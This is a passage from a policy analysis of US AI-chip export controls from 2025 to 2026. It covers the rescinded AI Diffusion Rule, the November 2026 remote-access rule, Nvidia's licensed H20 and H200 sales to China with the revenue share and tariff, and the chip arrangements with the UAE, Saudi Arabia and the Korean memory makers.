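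In comments to BIS, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the chip makers' American trade body, called the rule poorly calibrated and not based on accurate data. BIS had written that the rule would "address only the starkest risks," but SIA (2025) replied that it would cover a vast range of mainstream products, including older chips, whatever the buyer's purpose or the size of the computing cluster. SIA represented companies that stood to lose sales. It also overstated its point about cluster size, because the exception for small orders would have let a university or a start-up buy more than a thousand H100s a year without a licence.

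A more serious objection concerned the rule's treatment of friendly countries. BIS divided the European Union, placing France and Germany among the close allies but leaving out Poland and Portugal, which are also in NATO. It published no test that a country could pass to join that group. When BIS withdrew the rule, it said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to a second tier.

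No one can check these arguments against results, because exporters never had to follow the rule.

### Withdrawal two days before compliance

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on publication, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May 2025. On 13 May BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement staff not to apply it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS left the older chip controls in place and did not announce a replacement.

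In new guidance published the same day, officials warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world risked breaking US rules. They also warned that supplying chips to a data centre that trained AI models for Chinese companies could be a sign of a military end use, and that foreign companies doing such training might be added to the Entity List. The guidance did not forbid ordinary rentals.

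For the next 18 months, the published regulations did not match what BIS enforced. As of its last check on 26 August 2026, CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations, still showed the limit on how much computing power approved operators could place abroad. Exporters had to learn from announcements and lawyers' notes that BIS would not apply the limit.

*BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) compares BIS's withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule to throwing out a working toaster before buying another. It describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there rented computing power to Chinese companies. This trade began before the rule, so the withdrawal did not cause it, but the withdrawal did remove caps that would have limited how large the data centres in those countries could grow.

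### The remote access rule of November 2026

BIS published the replacement, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", on 19 November 2026. It removed the three groups, the caps and the control on model weights. BIS (2026) credited the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

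Its main requirement is the worldwide licence for chips going to data centres that supply companies from China and the other restricted countries with more than 12 million TPP in total. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's estimate that this threshold equals about 750 H100s or H200s. At the H100's score of 15,832 TPP, it equals about 758 H100s.

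A data centre at the threshold is small by the standards of leading AI developers. Running at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 758 H100s would need more than four years to perform the 10^26 operations at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights.

Operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing chips among their own buildings, because BIS adds together data centres that are connected to work as one pool, according to Holland & Knight. A customer could apparently still rent 500 chips from each of several unconnected operators. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran 2026) had described this weakness in February, when BIS and Congress were considering limits based on computing power. Experts consulted for the paper suggested that if a user could split a job among ten clusters, regulators might need a threshold ten times lower. Buyers had similarly used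 clusters to get around the old computer limit.

The licence requirement also applies when a foreign customer uses computing power to train models for a Chinese company. It does not apply to computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank products or videos, if someone files a report with BIS. Data centres that were already over the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. Legal 500 notes that BIS has not explained what happens to an operator that applies in time but is still waiting for a decision at the deadline, a serious omission because BIS has been slow to decide applications.

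BIS added a separate licence requirement for all covered chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, countries it considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion." Buyers with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). BIS now lists countries individually, whereas in 2025 it had divided almost the whole world into tiers.

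Exporters need a licence if they have "knowledge" of the restricted use, which includes being aware of a high probability of it, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Before shipping, an exporter must find out how the data centre checks its customers and whether Chinese or other restricted owners control any of them. Shipping is risky if the data centre refuses to answer, though lawyers interpret the refusal differently. Holland & Knight reads the rule as presuming that the exporter knows of a restricted use, while Jones Day describes the refusal as a warning sign that the exporter has to resolve.

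Even when no licence is needed, suppliers must tell buyers that a later change of use could require one. BIS usually lets foreign companies ignore American parts that make up a small share of a product's value, but not here. A server built abroad around a few controlled chips therefore falls under the rule.

The reinterpretation of the older wording, "for an entity", could also cover some smaller data centres. BIS now holds that since 2023 this wording has covered chips in a data centre where a Chinese company is the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. A hypothetical data centre in Norland has 500 H100s and rents 300 of them to a company in Shanghai. Its total of about 8 million TPP is well below the new threshold, but the Shanghai company uses 60 per cent of it. On BIS's reading, a supplier that knew of the arrangement in 2024 would have needed a licence at the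 time.

That reading is hard to reconcile with BIS's past advice. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier guidance that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend ECRA to cloud computing. The House had passed the bill, but it had not become law. WilmerHale takes this support as a sign that BIS thought it needed new powers.

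BIS has long attached conditions to how buyers use American goods, so its authority is probably clearer over new shipments than over chips that foreign companies already own and rent out. But doubts about its authority may matter less than they would for another agency. After the Changji Esquel case, a company would have to show that BIS had plainly broken a clear prohibition, and arguing that ECRA does not mention cloud computing may not be enough.

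### Why the 2022 limit outlasted the caps

The TPP limit of 4,800 has stayed in place through every policy change since the 2023 revision. The Trump administration kept it when it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review for China, but still required a licence for them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule restored the earlier country requirements, which the AI Diffusion Rule had replaced on paper.

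Timing partly explains the difference. The 2022 controls had been in force for more than two years when Trump took office, and abandoning them would have been a visible concession to China. The previous administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week, and exporters did not yet have to comply with it. Kessler could end it in practice with an instruction to his staff.

The choice of targets probably mattered too. The caps would have burdened buyers in most of the world, including NATO members, and the American companies that wanted to supply them. The administration that rejected the caps adopted the November 2026 rule, which also applies worldwide but falls most heavily on data centres with Chinese customers. One abandoned rule is too little evidence to tell whether the AI Diffusion Rule would have survived if BIS had published it a year earlier.

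The limit has also lasted because officials can loosen the controls without changing it. The H200's TPP is more than three times the limit, but since January 2026 BIS has been able to approve sales to China under a softer review policy. Access to chips has therefore changed more than the text of the limit.

BIS has not raised the figure as chips have improved, whereas officials kept raising the old limit on computers as ordinary machines caught up with it. The A100 is now more than six years old, and an exporter still needs a licence to send one to China.

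## Nvidia's H20 and H200 sales to China, 2025 to 2026

The Trump administration did not change the TPP limit on AI chips but negotiated over individual chips. In August 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December it offered similar terms for the much faster H200, with the revenue share raised to 25 per cent. Nvidia's sales of both chips stayed far below what Washington allowed, first because the Chinese government discouraged its companies from buying them and then because Nvidia stopped shipping in November 2026.

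### The H20 blocked and released

In April 2025 the US government sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence for H20s bound for China, although the chip fell below BIS's published limits. Officials could have lowered the limits for every exporter, but a letter was quicker. AMD faced a similar restriction on its MI308 chip and expected to lose about $800 million in stock and purchase commitments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump lightens chip bans on China*. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20s it could not sell and supplies it had already ordered, according to Game Industry Library (2025), which cites the company's accounts. It recovered a little that summer by selling about $650 million of H20s to a customer the restrictions did not cover, according to AlphaStreet.

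The United States was then negotiating a trade truce with China, first in Geneva and later in London. Hawkins (2025) reports in *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* that American officials insisted throughout the talks that the H20 was not up for discussion. In mid-July they told Nvidia and AMD that BIS would approve their licences after all. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had earlier denied that the H20 was part of any trade-off, called the restriction "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London." Washington had already lifted other controls, including one on chip design software, in return for more exports of Chinese rare-earth minerals.

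Lobbying played a part too. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump the week before the reversal. The letter had worked as a ban for three months, and BIS ended the ban by promising licences, without publishing anything.

In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. At the end of that month its finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts that Washington "has not published a regulation codifying such requirement" (Observer, *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates*, 2025). Nvidia thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter if "geopolitical" issues eased, but left those sales out of its forecast (Fortune, 2025). The government's share of them would have been $300 million to $750 million.

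By 26 October 2025, Nvidia had sold only about $50 million of H20s under licence, and the US government's share would have been about $7.5 million. The Chinese government had discouraged its companies from buying the chip, citing security risks, and Nvidia had reportedly halted production by late August.

### The offer on the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers in China" and that 25 per cent would go to the United States. According to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025), he said he had told Xi Jinping and that Xi had responded positively. The H200 was a much larger concession than the H20, with more than six times its TPP.

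Trump argued that the sales would cut demand for Chinese chips and so keep American firms ahead, Virginia Business' *US lawmakers want disclosure of license reviews for Nvidia H200 chip sales* reports. Some officials had similarly come to think that selling an older chip while withholding Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin generations could slow China's effort to replace American suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

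The argument depends on Chinese companies buying H200s instead of domestic chips and not using them to catch up in AI. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks, both Democrats, objected on the second point. In a letter published by Meeks's office, they cited ECRA's stated policy of restricting exports that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential, and asked the Commerce Department to disclose each approved licence within 48 hours.

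### The conditions in the January 2026 rule

BIS issued its rule on 13 January 2026, and it took effect two days later. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (BIS, 2026) that controls "should evolve with changes in technology." Applicants that meet every condition get case-by-case review, and the rest still face a presumption of denial. *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues, Covington & Burling, 2026) covers each condition.

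Under the rule, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Bandwidth is the rate at which the processor can read its memory, which TPP does not measure. The H200 is well inside both limits. AMD's MI325X, the other chip BIS named, only just fits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes a second by AMD's specifications. Nvidia's Blackwell chips exceed both limits.

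To protect American supply, the exporter must also certify that the chip is commercially available in the United States, report how many it has shipped to customers there, and show that sales to China will not delay American orders. It must also show that making chips for China will not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, pointed out that the H200's Hopper generation and the newer Blackwell chips use the same manufacturing technology at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. A new H200 for China could therefore take the place of a Blackwell chip for an American buyer. Nvidia could avoid this problem only by selling from stock.

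The volume limit for licensed exports to China and Macau is half the total computing power that the exporter has shipped to American customers in the same chip since the chip's launch. If Americans had bought a million H200s, Nvidia could send China 500,000. The allowance stops growing once American buyers move to newer chips. A chip designed for China alone, as the H20 was, would have no allowance.

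Before export, a laboratory must test the whole shipment or a representative sample to confirm the chips' specifications. The laboratory must be headquartered and located in the United States, and it must not be under Chinese control or connected to the seller or buyer.

The exporter must certify that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes and that no party to the sale is on the Entity List or under certain Treasury sanctions. Military users and listed organisations may not have remote access to the chips. The buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers, and the exporter must describe these and the site's physical security to BIS. The exporter must also identify intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must certify that the buyer will not pass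 a model's weights to anyone the licence does not cover.

Most of this information comes from the buyer, and BIS has few ways to check it inside China. Nvidia's applications named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called them "fake companies." *New York Times* reporters found empty offices at both companies' addresses, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). Mast did not say whether BIS had approved sales through the two companies.

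### How the government collected 25 per cent

These conditions do not include a payment. The United States collects money through an import tariff that Trump imposed by a separate proclamation, effective the same day as the rule, although Business Today reported that the rule itself gives the United States a 25 per cent cut of revenue.

The tariff applies to chips bound for China because the rule covers only exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and BIS still applies a presumption of denial to applications to ship it directly from there to China. Nvidia therefore brings the chips to the United States for testing and pays a tariff of 25 per cent of their value on entry. After testing, it can export them to China under licence. Imports that help build up the American technology supply chain are exempt, so the tariff falls mainly on chips that are later re-exported.

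Nvidia (2026) said in its quarterly report filed in August that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its Chinese customers and did not expect to. The tariff therefore came out of Nvidia's own margin, much as a share of revenue would have. But Nvidia owes a revenue share only when it makes a sale, whereas it owes the tariff when a chip enters the United States, so it has already paid if the Chinese government then refuses the chip.

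### Doubts about charging for a licence

Two American laws make it hard for the government to sell export permission. ECRA forbids any fee for submitting, processing or considering a licence application. The Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In 1998 the Supreme Court held that this clause exempted exporters from a harbour tax charged as a percentage of a cargo's value, because that value was a poor measure of the port services they had used. A 15 per cent share of H20 revenue had even less connection to any service.

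The government could argue that the payment was not a tax because Nvidia had agreed to it. It could also argue that H20s could go straight from Asia to China, and that goods that never enter the United States are not exported from any state. Neither argument addresses the ban on fees in ECRA, although officials could say that they were charging for the sale and not for the application. In August 2025 the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said only that the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and the mechanics.

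For the H200, the government avoided the problem of taxing exports by charging a tariff on import. A 1962 trade law lets the President impose tariffs on imports that he finds threaten national security, and the Supreme Court let President Ford use it in the 1970s to charge fees on imported oil. The H200 tariff is still open to the objection that it is a disguised export tax, since the chips enter the country only because BIS requires it, they leave again after testing, and many of those that stay are exempt. But the tariff also applies to chips that stay for non-exempt purposes, which makes it easier to defend as a genuine import tariff.

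Nvidia and AMD, which paid the charges, had the clearest legal interest in challenging them, but they were unlikely to sue because winning might have led to the loss of their licences. The Congressional Research Service suggested in *U.S. Export Controls and China* that Congress could examine whether the government had the authority to take proceeds from licensed sales. It also reported former officials' concern that trading export controls for revenue or trade concessions abandoned the long-standing US practice of refusing to bargain over them with China.

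### What BIS approved

Nvidia and AMD asked to send China 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026. By 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 of them, or 26 per cent, across 21 applications, according to licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published that November. Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, gives some of the figures by buyer, and they can be combined with the committee's totals:

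| Buyer | Chips approved | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | Half Nvidia, half AMD |
| ByteDance | About 150,000 | Half Nvidia, half AMD |
| DiDi | 99,780 | 24,780 Nvidia, 75,000 AMD |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | Nvidia |
| Baidu | 43,000 | Not reported |
| BYD | 4,000 | Not reported |

BIS seems to have capped what one supplier could sell to one buyer at 75,000 chips, since that figure recurs so often. Tencent, Baidu and BYD got everything they asked for, while Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it wanted. The volume limit would also have ruled out much of the total request if BIS applied it to all of an exporter's licences together, because American customers would have needed to buy 6.8 million H200s and MI325Xs to justify 3.4 million chips for China.

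Committee members objected most to the buyers. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies, together received approval for 272,000 chips, 31 per cent of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing," according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).

The percentage is slightly unfair to BIS, because only Tencent, which alone accounts for 17 per cent, had been on the Pentagon's list throughout. According to Business Today, the Pentagon added the other three in February 2026, quickly withdrew them and relisted them in June. In any case, the January rule does not exclude companies for being on that list. Its customer checks rely on the Entity List and on BIS's own definitions of military use.

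### What Nvidia shipped

None of the approved chips had reached a buyer by May. The orders Mathur describes are marked "not shipped" in the committee's records, and Reuters reported that month that about ten Chinese firms had clearance to buy the H200 but had received none. On 14 July Kessler told the committee of "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then BIS had approved more buyers, including a unit of ZTE, which was still on probation under its 2018 settlement.

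Nvidia's financial reports are consistent with Kessler's account. In its August report, the company said it had made "a fraction of the allowed shipments", which accounted for less than 1 per cent of its $89.0 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July, or less than $890 million. It also took a $0.4 billion charge in the first half of its financial year for H200s and supplies it no longer expected to need. Nvidia calls the licensed quantities "small amounts" in the report. They were small for Nvidia, but its approvals for Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DiDi alone covered about 250,000 chips.

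Sales rose in the next quarter. On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, told analysts that Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed "Hopper" data-centre products in the three months to 25 October. That was about 2.2 per cent of its data-centre revenue. Several news organisations reported the whole sum as H200 sales, but Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cautions that Hopper includes other chips and that Nvidia did not disclose the H200's share. The H20 is also a Hopper chip, and The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes both chips as available to vetted Chinese buyers.

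Nvidia's filings suggest that almost all of the $2.4 billion came from H200s. In its August report, Nvidia said that H200s shipped under the licensing programme and all Hopper products shipped to China each made up less than 1 per cent of data-centre revenue, and it mentioned no other Hopper chip going to China. Licensed H20 sales had reached only about $50 million by October 2025, two months after Nvidia reportedly halted production. The total may still include some H20s, since Nvidia has not published a breakdown.

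Nvidia did not publish the number of chips either. At about $25,000 per H200, which is on the low side of reported prices, $2.4 billion would have bought 96,000 chips. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* repeats a Reuters report that fits this estimate, in which several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Nvidia would then have delivered roughly a tenth as many chips in its best quarter as BIS had approved for both companies by May.

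Another Reuters figure is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter mainland China. Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales over the two quarters were at most $3.3 billion, which would be about $5,500 for each of those chips even if it had delivered no others. H200s sell for far more than that, so either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stock as sold, the estimate is too high, or many of the chips reached Hong Kong by another route.

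### Beijing as a reluctant buyer

China provided 26 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2021 but under 8 per cent in the first nine months of 2025, partly because of American controls. In August 2025 Huang still described China as a $50 billion opportunity. However, the Chinese government wants companies to buy chips from domestic suppliers such as Huawei and Cambricon, and the American controls had given those suppliers a protected market.

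Soon after Trump's December announcement, officials from China's planning agency and its industry ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many H200s they wanted and what for. The officials were considering import limits that depended on whether a company also bought Chinese chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia told customers that it hoped to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from stock by mid-February 2026, according to a Reuters report cited by Inc. Russia. Beijing had not yet approved any purchases, and it then reportedly told companies that it would allow H200 imports only in special cases, such as university research. As Flanagan and colleagues had warned might happen, Chinese regulators blocked much of what BIS licensed.

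By the summer Beijing had eased its restrictions slightly, and some of the largest internet companies received about 10,000 chips each. This looks more like rationing than a ban, since the companies got enough to continue their AI work but not enough to stop needing Huawei. Weak demand is a poor explanation for the low sales, because Alibaba alone had sought almost a million chips. Some requests were probably inflated, as applicants often ask for more than they expect to get, but even a small fraction of the 3.4 million chips requested would have been more than Beijing let in.

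Chinese companies could also do without H200s at home because they were renting Blackwell chips in South-East Asian data centres, for which they needed neither an American licence nor an import permit from Beijing. When BIS restricted these rentals on 16 November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China." The restriction may make H200s more attractive to Chinese buyers, but China's commerce ministry responded by promising countermeasures.

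### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November, the day after BIS announced its data-centre rule, Kress told analysts that "we are no longer shipping licensed Hopper data center products to China." She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. BIS had not revoked the licences. H200 deliveries had begun between the May reports and Kessler's testimony on 14 July, so the trade had lasted between four and six months by then.

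Kress also said that Nvidia's forecast included no licensed Hopper sales. The previous quarter's forecast had likewise assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China, but Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion. Her statement that shipments had stopped was new.

Beijing's restrictions are the most straightforward explanation for the halt. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told TechCrunch that China had largely refused to accept H200s even before Nvidia stopped sending them. With hundreds of thousands of chips waiting at the border, Nvidia had little reason to send more, particularly when it pays a 25 per cent tariff on each one. Yet $2.4 billion was Nvidia's best quarter for licensed sales to China, and sellers do not usually give up growing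 orders because they are smaller than hoped.

Huang, the strongest advocate of selling to China, had resigned on 12 November after reports of an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence and possibly helping to smuggle chips. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia's board set up a committee on national security and export controls on the day of Kress's announcement. The new chairman, Harvey Jones, said the next chief executive would need to "navigate those waters very carefully." Congress was investigating Nvidia's dealings in China, so the company had good reason to avoid any shipment that might reach the wrong buyer.

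Stopping also cost Nvidia relatively little. It was short of supply for its newer products, and the tariff had made H200 sales to China less profitable than sales elsewhere. The $2.4 billion it gave up was about 2 per cent of its revenue for the quarter. In 2025, by contrast, it spent months lobbying for permission to sell the H20 to China again.

Because the licences stood, Nvidia could resume shipping without a new decision from Washington. It would still need Beijing to let the chips in.

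## Arrangements with partner governments

The Chinese government kept out chips that Washington was willing to sell, but most American partners want the technology and will bargain for it. The Trump administration promised advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's two big memory-chip makers, depend on American permission to equip their factories in China. The Biden administration persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to limit sales of their chipmaking machines to China. The Dutch controls are still in force and have grown stricter since 2023, while the Korean companies, which had open-ended permission in 2023, must now renew it every year.

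### The Gulf agreements of 2025

On 15 May 2025, two days after BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes ten square miles of data centres that would draw 1 gigawatt of power at first and 5 gigawatts eventually. The Emirati AI company G42 would build the campus and run it with American partners. The UAE promised to stop chips from being diverted and to work with the US government on checking customers. Only large American cloud companies and other approved providers would be able to use the computing capacity.

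Bauerle Danzman (2026), in *A Strategy of Extraction*, puts the UAE's access at 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The AI Diffusion Rule's default cap would have allowed the country far fewer in total through 2027. She describes Saudi Arabia's arrangement, part of a $600 billion investment package, as comparable but gives no chip count. The Saudi and American governments did not conclude a memorandum on AI until November 2025.

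Bauerle Danzman, who teaches international studies at Indiana University, argues that the administration bundles policy concessions with investment pledges and private business. By her account, Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff brokered the UAE chip deal. Around the same time, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX bought $2 billion of digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company whose co-founders include Witkoff and Trump. G42 and MGX have the same chairman, the UAE's national security adviser. This is good evidence of a conflict of interest, but it does not show that the UAE got the chips because of the purchase. The UAE had other claims to favourable treatment, since the Biden administration had made it a Major Defense Partner in September 2024 and G42 had already promised to divest from Huawei.

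### Licences for G42, Humain and the cloud companies

BIS approved American companies first, clearing Microsoft and Oracle by early November 2025 to use advanced chips in projects in the UAE. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his company had to meet "very strict conditions." Later that month the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and to Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. According to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*, each could buy chips with the computing power of 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, then Nvidia's most advanced product. G42's allowance equalled 7 per cent of the 500,000 chips promised to the UAE for a single year, although American companies would presumably take much of that total.

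The Commerce Department said the approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements." People familiar with the deals told Bloomberg that they included terms against diverting technology to hostile countries, but would not describe the conditions on the two companies. By contrast, BIS published its conditions for the H200 in the Federal Register two months later. Without seeing the Gulf terms, outsiders cannot tell whether G42 or Humain has broken them, or whether BIS would have good grounds for cancelling a licence.

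In February 2026, G42 announced that it intended to develop an "assurance" system that would track chips cryptographically and verify who was using them. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told a House committee that the system could give American policymakers "total transparency" about G42's computing clusters in the UAE (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*), but he also called it a voluntary pilot.

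### From licences to a list of approved users

In July 2026 BIS gave the UAE a standing status in the export regulations. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the country into a group with close American allies, citing military cooperation against Iran and the May 2025 technology deal. Exporters still need a licence to send advanced AI chips there, but not if every recipient and user is on an approved list. The terms differ by user:

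| User | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies | No licence needed, no end date |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence needed, no end date |
| G42 and the computing company Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| MGX | Licence needed, but BIS "intends to favorably review" applications |
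| Other companies in the UAE | Licence needed unless BIS adds them to the list |

The April 2027 deadline applies only to G42 and Core42, although EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) describes the UAE's access as running out then. If the two have not become "U.S. companies" by that date, they must apply to stay on the list. The rule doesn't specify what becoming a US company involves, but it might mean moving their headquarters, accepting an American parent or changing their shareholders. June Park, a political economist quoted by EnterpriseAM, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the status without restructuring either company.

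The deadline works as a snapback, meaning that a suspended restriction returns automatically on a set date. The companies' access would end unless BIS issued a notice to extend it. G42 has a separate licence from November 2025, so it could presumably keep buying under that.

Companies applying to join the list can expect a faster decision than ordinary licence applicants. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments, which usually review ordinary applications, have no stated role. BIS expected the new status to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year.

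The UAE licence requirement in the November 2026 rule mostly preserved what BIS already had, although Holland & Knight lists it among the new measures. The UAE had needed licences because it belonged to a group of countries under missile-technology restrictions. When BIS removed the UAE from that group in July, it kept the chip requirement by naming the country separately. For the most powerful chips, BIS relied on the worldwide requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it otherwise enforced only for certain countries. BIS repealed that requirement in November, so it had to include the UAE in the new rule.

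An approved company is still subject to some controls. The July rule kept BIS's restrictions on particular uses and users, and BIS made its November limit on remote access one of them. If an approved data centre in Abu Dhabi gave Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP of computing, its suppliers would apparently need a licence.

Saudi Arabia has no equivalent status. Park notes that Humain relies on a licence that BIS can revoke for a particular product or user. She attributes the difference partly to the UAE's closer defence ties and to the American export control officer stationed there. The UAE also concluded its framework six months before Saudi Arabia signed its memorandum, though Park gives this less weight.

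### How much has reached the Gulf

Nobody appears to have published a count of the chips delivered to either country, so construction progress is the best available guide to deliveries. An executive at the developer, Khazna Data Centers, said in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) that two 100-megawatt buildings were enclosed about a year after the announcement. Khazna expected to hand over the first 200 megawatts, 4 per cent of the planned campus, to customers by the end of 2026.

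Elsewhere in the UAE, the Abu Dhabi company Aleria said in August that its Nvidia systems were already running work for the government and that it would add 28 racks of Nvidia's newest machines (Khaleej Times, *Abu Dhabi's Aleria to deploy sovereign AI*, 2026). Aleria was not on BIS's July list, so its suppliers would have needed licences.

The war with Iran has not stopped construction, but it has shown that the trade depends on more than legal permission. Drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March. In September, Amazon said it could not restore data held only in one of its zones there.

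Politics in Washington could also interrupt the trade. Democrats in Congress questioned whether another Emirati investment, a $500 million purchase of 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, had influenced the chip approvals. They said they would investigate if they won control of Congress, and in November they won both houses. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told EnterpriseAM that he found a complete reversal hard to imagine, because American cloud companies and the Gulf states had come to depend on each other.

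### The Korean plants in China

Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China with American equipment. SK Hynix agreed to buy Intel's factory in Dalian for $9 billion in 2020 and took control shortly before the United States restricted sales of chipmaking tools to advanced plants in China. The factory makes NAND, a type of memory that keeps data when the power is off.

Washington at first waived the restrictions for foreign-owned plants. In 2023 BIS expanded SK Hynix's status as a "validated end user", a company that can receive specified American goods without a licence for each order. This effectively let SK Hynix bring in American tools indefinitely, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (2026). Samsung and the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC held similar authorisations.

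The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes these authorisations in its regulations, but they are not secure, because it can delete a company as easily as it adds one. In December 2024 it removed some companies from the programme in the same package as its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). In August 2025 the Commerce Department called the foreign chip makers' status a "Biden-era loophole", and that status ended at the end of that year. Their indefinite permission had lasted between two and three years.

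BIS replaced it with annual licences. Techzine's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK Hynix temporary leeway in China* reported that BIS let the two companies continue to receive equipment in 2026. The licences limit quantities and don't cover tools for expanding a plant or upgrading its technology. The companies can therefore keep the factories running, but in principle they can't keep them competitive.

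Maintenance and upgrades are hard to tell apart in a chip factory. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reports that both companies are raising equipment spending at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027 and upgrading existing lines, even though their access to Western tools has become less predictable. They may be using equipment that needs no American licence, or BIS may be interpreting "upgrade" narrowly. The uncertainty may also encourage them to buy equipment now in case they lose access later.

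### The negotiations for 2027

By early November 2026, SK Hynix had not secured its 2027 licence to maintain its Dalian factory. AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), a Reuters report, describes talks over that licence and separate talks over new equipment for an empty clean room at the factory. SK Hynix wants to fill the room, but BIS regards this as a possible expansion.

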